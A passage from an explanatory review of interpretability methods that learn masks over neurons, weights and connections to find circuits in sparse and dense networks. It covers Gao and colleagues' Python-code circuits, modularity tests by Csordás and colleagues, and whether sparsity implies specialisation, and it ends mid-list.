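The substitute in the fourth step is a version of the straight-through estimator that edge-popup uses, which gives the hard switch an artificial slope in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The original version uses a slope of 1. Gao and colleagues use the slope of a sigmoid (the logistic function σ), which with simple gradient descent gives

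change in m = −α · (∂L/∂b + λ) · σ(m)(1 − σ(m))

Here b is the node's on/off value, L is the task loss, λ is the penalty per node and α is the learning rate. Gao and colleagues also tune the sigmoid's sharpness, which this formula sets to 1.

### Updates on the three-neuron network

The small network from the first section, with output y = A + B + 0.2C, can show how the scores move. In this example, the target is 1 for "different" and 0 for "same". The loss is the average squared error over the four inputs, which is easier to calculate by hand than the loss Gao and colleagues use. The neurons' average outputs are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.625. All three scores start at 0.1, with λ = 0.02 and α = 10.

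For neuron C, ∂L/∂b is the average of 2(y − target) · 0.2 · (C − 0.625) over the four inputs. Input (1, 1) contributes 0.105, inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute −0.005 each, and input (0, 0) contributes 0, so the average is 0.0238. The sigmoid's slope at 0.1 is 0.249. C's score therefore changes by −10 · (0.0238 + 0.02) · 0.249 = −0.109, which switches the neuron off. For A and B, ∂L/∂b is −0.0125, and their scores fall by only 0.019.

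| After update | Score of A and of B | Score of C | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.01 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.06 | A, B |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.11 | None |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.22 | A, B |

The third update removes A and B, the two neurons required for the task. With C fixed at its average, y is too high by 0.125 on all four inputs, and the estimated gradient for A and B is exactly zero, so only the sparsity penalty changes their scores. Removing A alone would raise the squared error from 0.016 to 0.203, but the estimator uses the slope at the current setting, which doesn't reflect the effect of switching a neuron off completely. Once both neurons are off, the gradient is large and turns them back on.

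Bengio and colleagues note that the estimator is biased, and that its gradient is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of neurons but not through several layers. They got better results when they didn't multiply the gradient by the sigmoid's slope.

With a constant learning rate, A and B would drift down and drop out again. Gao and colleagues reduce the learning rate steadily during training. They also run a bisection at the end, so the result doesn't depend on which nodes happened to be on at the last update. The number of nodes the bisection selects sometimes differs a lot from the number that were on when training stopped. The final shift also helps in this example, because subtracting 0.125 from y makes all four outputs exactly right.

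Keeping the scores between −1 and 1 avoids the saturation that probably held back TauGate's thresholds. At either limit, the sigmoid's slope is 0.197, or 79% of its maximum, so training can still restore a discarded node. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses the same kind of gate on whole attention heads in frozen models to reduce verbatim memorisation. Its scores start at 5, where the slope is about 1/38 of its value at zero.

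The method needs a lot of tuning. Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings, and say that the early runs generally gave poor results.

### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one task, it must use the line that created a variable to determine whether the variable is a set or a string. In another, the correct continuation after a loop's opening depends on whether the loop is a "for" or a "while" loop.

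At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly 16 times fewer edges, averaged across tasks, than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes. Ten nodes that feed ten others have about 100 edges between them in a dense network, because nearly every weight is nonzero, but only the few that survived training in a sparse one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes and still mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models, while questioning whether the full models work the way the circuits do.

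Learning the masks also produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss. In the test of necessity, removing a circuit made task performance collapse, and removing a larger circuit lowered it slightly further.

Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues have not managed to extend this result beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

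### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and likewise for single quotes. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that does this almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues draw every node and edge, and the circuit works in four steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects double quotes and another detects single quotes.
2. These neurons write to two channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
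3. An attention head finds the opening quote. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies "values" mainly from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from the channel that detects any quote, so the head copies from the opening quote and ignores the text in between. The value comes from the channel that gives the type of quote.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

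The head appears to use the same query at every position. When Gao and colleagues tested this on general Python code, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

They also studied the nodes outside the task, across the whole pretraining data. There, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a clean example, and some of the others don't have a single meaning.

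The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without starting from a particular task.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit is the list-closing one from the first section, which decides between one closing bracket and two. An attention head carries an "open bracket" signal in one of its value channels. The head's queries are close to zero, so it weights all earlier tokens equally and averages the signal over them. The model uses this average to estimate how deeply the list is nested. A second head promotes the double closing bracket only if the estimate exceeds a fixed cut-off.

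Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector outputs 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but two among 40 average 0.05, the same as one among 20. A long nested list can therefore have the same average as a short flat one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this dilution in the unmasked model. They also predicted the opposite error. When they put an unmatched open bracket in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

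Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. But if many models fail on long lists, the failure alone is weaker evidence for this mechanism. The more specific evidence is that the sparse model's errors vary with the strength of the channel that carries the average.

Gao and colleagues had to edit the circuit by hand. A later attention block writes nearly the same signal as an earlier one to the same channel, apparently to amplify it, so they removed the later block's contribution and scaled up the earlier one's to compensate. To check that the two were redundant, they replaced the later signal with a linear function of the earlier one. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the later signal. They warn that rescaling can hide other roles that a node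 plays.

This example also shows why knowing which gates are open may not be enough to explain a circuit. The nesting channel takes different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list, and the circuit's answer depends on that value. Gao and colleagues tested how often such detail matters by restricting each node in a circuit to two values. The circuits often, but not always, still worked.

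The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type, and a later head uses the name to look the type up.

### Limits of the method

The pruning algorithm often leaves nodes that have almost no effect, and a person must then remove them. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

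Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, partly because GPUs are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

They have therefore tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one, training the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, have the same goal but aim to avoid the computation needed to train a sparse model.

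Fixing removed nodes at their averages is also an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each one with values it takes on other, randomly chosen text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and say their circuits do not fully meet it. But they argue that unusual internal values should harm performance much more often than help it, so a circuit that works despite them is unlikely to be an accident. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues instead that fixing nodes at zero or at their averages can produce circuits that compensate for the disturbance rather than work as the model normally does.

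That paper replaces a removed node's value with the one it has on a slightly altered prompt. Gao and colleagues tried a similar replacement and found that circuits scored well too easily. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the nodes that copy the name have the same values in both. Replacing those values changes nothing, so the method leaves the nodes out even though the model needs them. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines which nodes count as part of the circuit.

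### Masks on connections

A mask can also switch off the connections between components rather than the components themselves. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) freeze a model's weights and learn one switch for each connection between attention heads and MLP blocks. A removed connection carries the value it would have on an altered prompt. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, their method matched an earlier search method with 2.65 times fewer connections in GPT-2 small. It also recovered the exact circuits in two models that researchers had compiled from known programs, a check that isn't possible on ordinary models. In CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, they kept 1,041 of 3.9 million connections and got 79% accuracy on true-or-false logic problems, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite the similar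 accuracies, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time. The 1,041 connections are also much harder to interpret than the 9 single weights in the string-closing circuit, because each one joins whole components containing many weights. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit.

### Reading single weights

A mask learned for one task can't show what its nodes do on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore start from individual weights instead of tasks. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that describes when the weight matters.

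They then use the function as a gate. They restore the weight only where the function returns "true" and measure how much of the lost performance comes back, which they call the recovery. They also do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function returns "false", which gives the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A function that picked positions at random would score about the fraction of positions it picked, so chance would typically give at most 0.5.

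The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed on text not used to write the descriptions. The stricter figure includes only weights whose average score over ten such samples reliably passes.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
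| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models, which share an architecture. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's in the looser test and about six times in the stricter one. The absolute rates are less certain, because they varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The order of the four models stayed the same.

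A node mask keeps or drops a whole neuron, so it can miss distinctions visible in the neuron's individual weights. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

A weight's score can depend heavily on the form of the description. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A function that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Most of the weights that failed may therefore have done so because the functions were too simple, or because the weights' effects were too small to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that their descriptions cover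 only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

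## Whether sparser gates mean more specialised neurons

Specialisation depends on which neurons are active for which task, whereas the share of strongly open gates measures only how many are active. Two tasks that each use 10% of a network's neurons might use the same 10% or have none in common. Ghasemlou nevertheless treats this share as a sign of specialisation. That inference is tempting because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe more of the weights in a sparse model than in a dense one of the same design.

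### Measuring overlap

Suppose we learn one mask for task A and another for task B over the same frozen network. We can then calculate:

- the share on, which is the fraction of units that a mask keeps
- the Jaccard index from the rotation experiment, or shared units divided by units in either mask (also called IoU)
- the relative overlap, which is the number of units in both masks divided by the size of the smaller mask
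- inverted-mask accuracy, which is the accuracy on each task when only the units *outside* A's mask stay on

The relative overlap is useful when the masks differ in size. In a layer of 100 neurons, suppose A's mask keeps 20 neurons and B's keeps 76, including all of A's. The relative overlap is 1, but the Jaccard index is only 20/76, or 0.26. A reader who saw only the Jaccard index might miss that B's mask includes every neuron in A's, and conclude that the tasks use mostly different neurons.

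Random masks also overlap. If two masks each keep a random share p of N units, a given unit is in both with probability p², so they have about p²N units in common. The number in at least one is pN + pN − p²N, which gives a Jaccard index of about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

| Share on (p) | Jaccard index expected by chance | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.16 | 0 |
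| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

So a score of 0.5 is about three times the chance level when each mask keeps 28% of the units, and it is impossible when each keeps 90%. If Ghasemlou's masks did keep 28% of the neurons, even the two orientations with the lowest overlap in the rotation experiment shared more neurons than expected by chance. The formula also shows that overlap falls as masks get sparser, even if the units are chosen without regard to the task.

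The chance level should be calculated layer by layer. If random masks keep 90% of one layer and 10% of another of the same size, they keep half of the units overall, and the formula gives a chance level of 0.33. The actual chance level across both layers is 0.69, because almost all of the overlap is in the dense layer.

Inverting task A's mask tests whether the units it selects are necessary for A and for a second task, B. If A fails and B still works, the tasks depend on different units. If both fail, the tasks share units or the removal did general damage. If both still work, the network has spare units that can do A, so A's mask was sufficient but not necessary.

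### Learning a mask for each function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used these measures to test whether ordinary networks separate different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function comes up twice. They masked individual weights instead of neurons because two functions can share a neuron that only passes a signal along, even though different weights compute each function.

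They first trained a network on the whole task and froze it. They then learned a mask for each function as follows:

1. Give every frozen weight a number m, which starts at about 2.2.
2. On each pass, add random noise to m and keep the weight if the sum is positive. The noise has a logistic distribution, which makes the probability of keeping the weight exactly σ(m), or 90% at the start.
3. Update m with a straight-through estimator that uses the slope of the logistic function.
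4. Add λ times the sum of all the m values to the loss. This pushes every m down at the same rate, so a weight survives only if the task pushes its m back up.
5. After training, keep the weights whose m is positive.

The penalty strength, λ, affects the answer. If it is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and appear to share more than they do. If it is too high, they lose weights that the function requires. Csordás and colleagues therefore learned a mask for the whole task first, raised λ until accuracy began to drop, and then lowered it slightly.

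They also checked how much a mask depends on chance during training. Two masks learned separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes had an average Jaccard index of 0.93. The rotation experiment lacked this kind of baseline.

### Two operations with the same inputs and outputs

In their first task, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99 and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specifies which operation to perform. One network was a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

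| Weights left on | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask lets the network perform its own operation but not the other. With the addition mask on, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM's wrong answers were mostly neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are more entangled.

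The inverted masks separate the two operations less cleanly. In the feedforward network, multiplication still works 69% of the time without the addition weights, but addition mostly fails without the multiplication weights. In the LSTM, removing either set ruins both operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but limited. Some of the asymmetry may arise because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them does more damage. Removing the same number of random weights would show how much. The size difference also caps the Jaccard index at 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if every addition weight also served multiplication.

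The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Some of the shared weights may belong to the switch that selects the operation.

### The same operation twice

The second task reverses the design by using separate input and output neurons for the same operation. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and outputs a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. One set of hidden weights could do both sums. The feedforward network can't do both at once with the same weights, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero.

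| Weights left on | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Guessing would give 1% accuracy. Removing the weights for one sum barely affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. An LSTM that received the pairs one after the other, and so did not need to compute both sums at once, gave much the same result.

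The sums have separate inputs and outputs, so they can't share weights in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, applying the inverted mask only to the hidden layers and keeping every input and output weight that the whole task needed. Without the hidden weights for a + b, the feedforward network got 7% of those sums and 62% of the others right, while the LSTM got 16% and 97%. The separation thus extends to the hidden layers, though less cleanly in the feedforward network.

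However, when Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers completely unmasked, the network got about 90% of both sums right, even with the hidden weights for one of them removed. The remaining hidden weights could evidently also do that sum, provided they had input and output connections that the masks had discarded. So the learned mask had found one of several subnetworks for the sum. Csordás and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but whether the outer layers are masked can reverse the result of the inverted-mask test.

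To check whether the method could detect sharing, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum onto the other after training, which made the two sums indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then shared almost all of their hidden weights.

Together, the two tasks suggest that overlap depends more on shared inputs and outputs than on shared function. Csordás and colleagues offer an explanation. To reuse a set of weights, a network must bring data from different places to those weights in the same format. But an ordinary network uses the same kind of weights to move data and to transform it, and training rarely finds weights that move data without changing it.

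They saw the same lack of reuse when one network learned a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so all the later layers could have stayed the same. But each new task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones while the network still had free capacity, and shared more only as its layers filled up. The amount of overlap therefore reflects how crowded a network is as well as how it divides its work. The proportion of shared weights also changed with network size in the addition and multiplication task.

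### Weights for one class or one pattern

Csordás and colleagues also looked for specialisation in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They learned one mask on all ten classes and another with one class left out, keeping that class's output weights in place. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. In ResNet-110, the fall was close to 100% for some classes. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

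This probably overstates how many weights serve only one class. When a mask is trained without aeroplanes, the answer "aeroplane" is always wrong, so training favours removing any weights that promote it. Some of the drop may come from this suppression rather than from the loss of weights used only for aeroplanes.

Specialised weights don't always perform reusable operations, either. SCAN is a set of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then learned masks on a subset in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations. If the full networks had used one general rule for "twice", the masks should have kept it, because the subset still contained phrases like "walk twice". The networks evidently had separate weights specialised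 for particular combinations of words in the data.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Each example needs only addition or only multiplication. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, instead studied tasks in which the network must combine two judgements on every example. One task shows four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network must pick the image that breaks this rule. It could judge "inside" and "touching" separately, or match each image to a template for the combination.

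Lepori and colleagues trained networks until they were over 99% accurate, froze them, and learned a weight mask for "inside" alone. They then tested the masked networks on two sets of problems. In the first set, the odd image out had touching shapes with neither inside the other, so only "inside" could identify it. The second set could be solved only by using "touching". If a network judges the two separately, it should do better on the first set with the mask and on the second with the mask inverted.

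Most results followed this pattern, both in the image classifier ResNet-50 and in BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT that received similar problems about grammar. But the separation was often incomplete. In ResNet-50 networks trained to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, "touching" had a compact subnetwork of its own, while the number of shapes seemed to be spread across the weights.

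Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on randomly initialised networks. Three of the ResNet-50 results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. A mask can therefore favour one judgement over another even when the network has learned neither, as we would expect from supermasks. The other results did differ from the control, which is good evidence that training can separate two parts of a task even when both use the same inputs and outputs.

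Starting from weights pretrained on ordinary text also made BERT-Small produce separate subnetworks more reliably, but pretraining did not help for images. The networks' final sparsity explains neither result, because all the base networks were dense.

### Sparse wiring between modules

Sparse *connections* might force specialisation, since parts of a network that can barely communicate have to work alone. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using two modules of 100 recurrent neurons. Each module receives its own MNIST digit, and the network must output one of the two digits, depending on whether they have the same parity. The modules need to exchange only one bit, whether their digit is odd, so each could specialise in reading its own digit.

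Béna and Goodman varied the connections between the modules from a single one in each direction to all 10,000. They then measured specialisation in three ways:

- They learned masks for recognising each digit with the edge-popup algorithm, keeping 5% of the weights, and counted how many of the kept weights lay in each module.
- They retrained a small output layer on each module, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to see which digit it could recognise.
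- They compared each module's activity on pairs of examples that had one digit in common.

For all three, the score is the result for the module's own digit minus the result for the other digit, divided by their sum. A score of 1 means complete specialisation and 0 means none. For example, if a module contains 90% of the mask for its own digit and 10% of the mask for the other digit, its score is 0.8.

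All three measures of specialisation rose as connections became sparser. The mask measure rose gradually from the start but stayed modest until about 11% of the possible connections were left, while the other two began to rise only when fewer than 1% were left. When 18% of the connections between modules and all of those within them were left, the modules showed little or no specialisation, even though a standard measure of modular wiring reaches 0.35 out of a possible 0.5 at that level.

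The masks performed much better on trained networks than on random ones, as one of the earlier controls required. In a later and broader study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation also requires inputs with clearly separable features, appears mainly when the network has few resources, and changes over time as information flows between modules. Fixed masks can't capture those changes because they are the same at every time step.

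### A network that shrinks to eight neurons

Sometimes training itself leaves only a few neurons in use, and their number is a clue to how the network computes its answer. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on strings of 40 bits, each +1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of three particular bits, and the network had to learn which three. It first fitted the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, it suddenly generalised, which is called grokking.

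Merrill and colleagues found the active subnetwork by removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and looking for the fewest they could keep without changing any prediction. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise. It ended at 6 in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

Three bits have eight possible patterns, so a network can compute their product with eight neurons, each of which responds to one pattern. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is positive only when all three bits are +1. Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six neurons. They speculate that the trained networks use some version of these two constructions, but the only evidence is that the neuron counts match. Recording which patterns switch each neuron on would test the idea.

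There is also a construction with four neurons, which training did not find. It works with the sum of the three bits, X, and its neurons compute 1, ReLU(X − 1), ReLU(X + 1) and ReLU(−X − 1). We can count how many of the eight patterns activate each neuron in the three constructions:

| Neurons | Patterns that activate each neuron | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 for all eight | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.7 |
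| 4 | 8, 4, 1, 1 | 3.5 |

The networks with fewer neurons are less specialised, because each neuron has to serve more patterns. If a task involves a fixed number of distinctions, a network can use fewer neurons when each one helps make several of those distinctions. A strong penalty on the number of open gates could therefore favour shared neurons over specialised ones.

### Pruning trained networks

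The most direct way to test whether sparsity causes specialisation is to prune a trained network and check whether its neurons become more selective. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They followed the lottery-ticket procedure, but reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training rather than their initial values.

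They then compared 2,048 channels with a set of images in which people had labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes. A channel counted as interpretable if the regions where it was most active overlapped with one of these concepts at a Jaccard index above 0.05. As weights were removed, the number of interpretable channels stayed level until about 17% of the weights were left, then fell along with accuracy.

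With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Frankle and Bau point out that they removed weights and left every channel in place, so pruning whole channels might have a different effect.

*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports a partial exception. After several rounds of pruning, with the remaining weights reset to their random starting values, some channels responded to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining. This shows that a mask can create a selective neuron, which fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that masking is a form of training.

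The newest evidence comes from vision transformers, which apply the usual design of language models to images. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights of the DeiT-III model and fine-tuned it to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang also fine-tuned the dense, unpruned model. The table shows how well important neurons in the last block distinguish one class of image from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also shows how many classes a neuron's strongest responses are spread over, calculated from the entropy Zhang reports.

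| Model | Separation of one class from the rest | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.853 | 25 |
| Dense, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 30 |
| 70% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 30 |
| 90% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 0.774 | 45 |

Neither pruned model has more selective neurons than the original. Their neurons are much less selective, but the control shows that most of this change came from fine-tuning rather than pruning. Relative to the control, 70% pruning slightly improved the separation of classes, but it worsened it in a second model, DeiT-B.

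Zhang also learned masks to find a circuit for each of 100 classes, using a method based on Gao and colleagues'. Circuits had about 3 times fewer weights in the 70% pruned model than in the dense model, and about 9 times fewer in the 90% pruned model. Removing the same proportions of weights at random would shrink any circuit by slightly more, about 3.3 and 10 times. The circuits' share of the network's nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% in the dense model to 15.8% in both pruned models. Circuits for different classes overlapped no less than in the dense model, and slightly more at 90% sparsity.

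In the dense model, different classes already depended on somewhat different weights. Zhang pruned the model without fine-tuning, then restored the weights that pruning had removed from one class's circuit. Pruning cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in their circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the right class. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits, or from random parts of the network, undid at most 42%. Making the network sparse wasn't necessary to find the weights each class depended on, and it didn't separate them further.

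Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes weights after dense training has organised the computation. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in models that were sparse during training. Zhang hasn't tested the explanation on vision transformers trained with sparse weights from the start.

### Gates trained together with the weights

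If that explanation is right, gates should do more for specialisation when the weights can adapt to them. In *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks*, Ehteshami Bejnordi, Blankevoort and Welling (2019) trained image classifiers in which a small side network uses each image's channel averages to select which channels of the next layer to compute. They trained the gates and weights together from the start.

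Early in training, many gates became always open or always closed. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes each gate to be open for some images and closed for others. They gradually removed this term and then added a penalty on open gates. They compared the result with a network trained with only the penalty. Both networks were versions of ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, each with 60% of its gates closed on average.

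The two networks were equally sparse, but most gates in the first switched on and off depending on the image, while the second had turned many off permanently. At the same sparsity, the overlap between the gates active for different images can vary widely. If the same 40% of gates are open for every image, the active sets of any two images have a Jaccard index of 1. If each gate opens independently for a random 40% of images, the index is only 0.25.

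The network with switching gates also reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 that used about as much computation. Similar kinds of image opened similar gates, and some gates opened only for a narrow range of categories, such as large animals in water. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues chose these examples from gates that rarely open, because such gates are more specialised, so the examples don't show what a typical gate does.

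*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) takes joint training much further. The design replaces a language model's ordinary neuron layers with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a gating network selects eight neurons from the pool, and their outputs are added together. The full layer does this in several parallel groups. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of these layers' parameters are active for any one token. With the same computing budget, the models predicted text at least as well as several standard designs.

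Schug trained a small four-layer version on simple children's stories and compared the sets of neurons selected for different tokens. The sets formed clusters for punctuation, names, pronouns and forms of "to be". The sets most similar to that for "dog" came from words like "cat", "kitten" and "mouse".

Clusters alone are weak evidence that gating made the neurons specialised. The sets of active neurons in Srivastava and colleagues' plain ReLU network also clustered by digit, and Williams and colleagues found task-specific groups after training only biases. Schug's causal test is more informative. For a prompt such as "The turtle was", Schug replaced the selected neurons and their gate values with those from a prompt about a different noun, leaving the data that passed through them unchanged. The model's preference shifted only moderately towards the adjective that goes with the other noun.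 The effect was larger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction. So the choice of neurons carries some of the model's knowledge about each noun, but much of it must be elsewhere.

### When sparsity tracks specialisation

With frozen weights, a higher threshold can make a neuron look more specialised without changing what it detects. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 2 for images of the digit 3 and 1 for images of the digit 8. With τ = 0, the neuron fires for 98% of the 3s and 84% of the 8s. With τ = 3, it fires for 16% of the 3s and 2.3% of the 8s. The higher threshold makes the neuron about seven times as likely to fire for a 3 as for an 8, but it misses most of the 3s. Its pre-activation distinguishes the two digits exactly as well as before.

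Sparsity is therefore better evidence of specialisation when the weights were trained under the sparsity constraint and the training rewarded units for differing from one another. The switching gates meet both conditions, and Béna and Goodman's two modules nearly do when only a few connections join them. Pruning after training meets neither, and the number of remaining units then mostly reflects the strength of the penalty, the width of the network and the difficulty of the task.

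TauGate's weights are frozen, so the claim that its neurons are specialised has to rest on a comparison between tasks. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used a suitable control in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided the neurons of trained networks into clusters, removed each cluster, and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important, but in some networks the average cluster was no more important than a random group. A network can therefore contain a few specialised groups that an average over all groups would hide.

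For the rotation experiment, this means running the missing necessity test on both rotated and upright digits. The neurons in the mask for rotated digits would be specialised for rotation if removing them hurt accuracy much more on rotated digits than on upright ones, and removing random groups of the same size produced no such gap. This would be true whether they made up 5% of the network or 50%.

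## Why a mask that works may not be the mechanism

A mask can pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity and still mislead us about the network. Many other masks might pass too, leaving us no reason to prefer this one. Or the masked network might compute the right answers differently from the full network. Either problem can occur without the other. If we add exact copies of neurons A and B to the three-neuron network from the first section, the original pair and the copied pair are both faithful to the full network's computation, but neither is unique. Conversely, a search could return the same mask every time even though that mask misrepresents how the full network computes its answers.

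### Counting the subnetworks of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and does the same task as the three-neuron network, which is to tell whether two inputs differ (XOR). They ran every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 classified every validation input correctly.

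They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork as a circuit of logic gates. The check goes layer by layer:

1. Record a neuron's activation for every combination of values that it can receive.
2. Look for a cut-off that splits these activations into a high group and a low group. Call the high group 1 and the low group 0. The resulting pattern is the neuron's gate, such as AND or OR.
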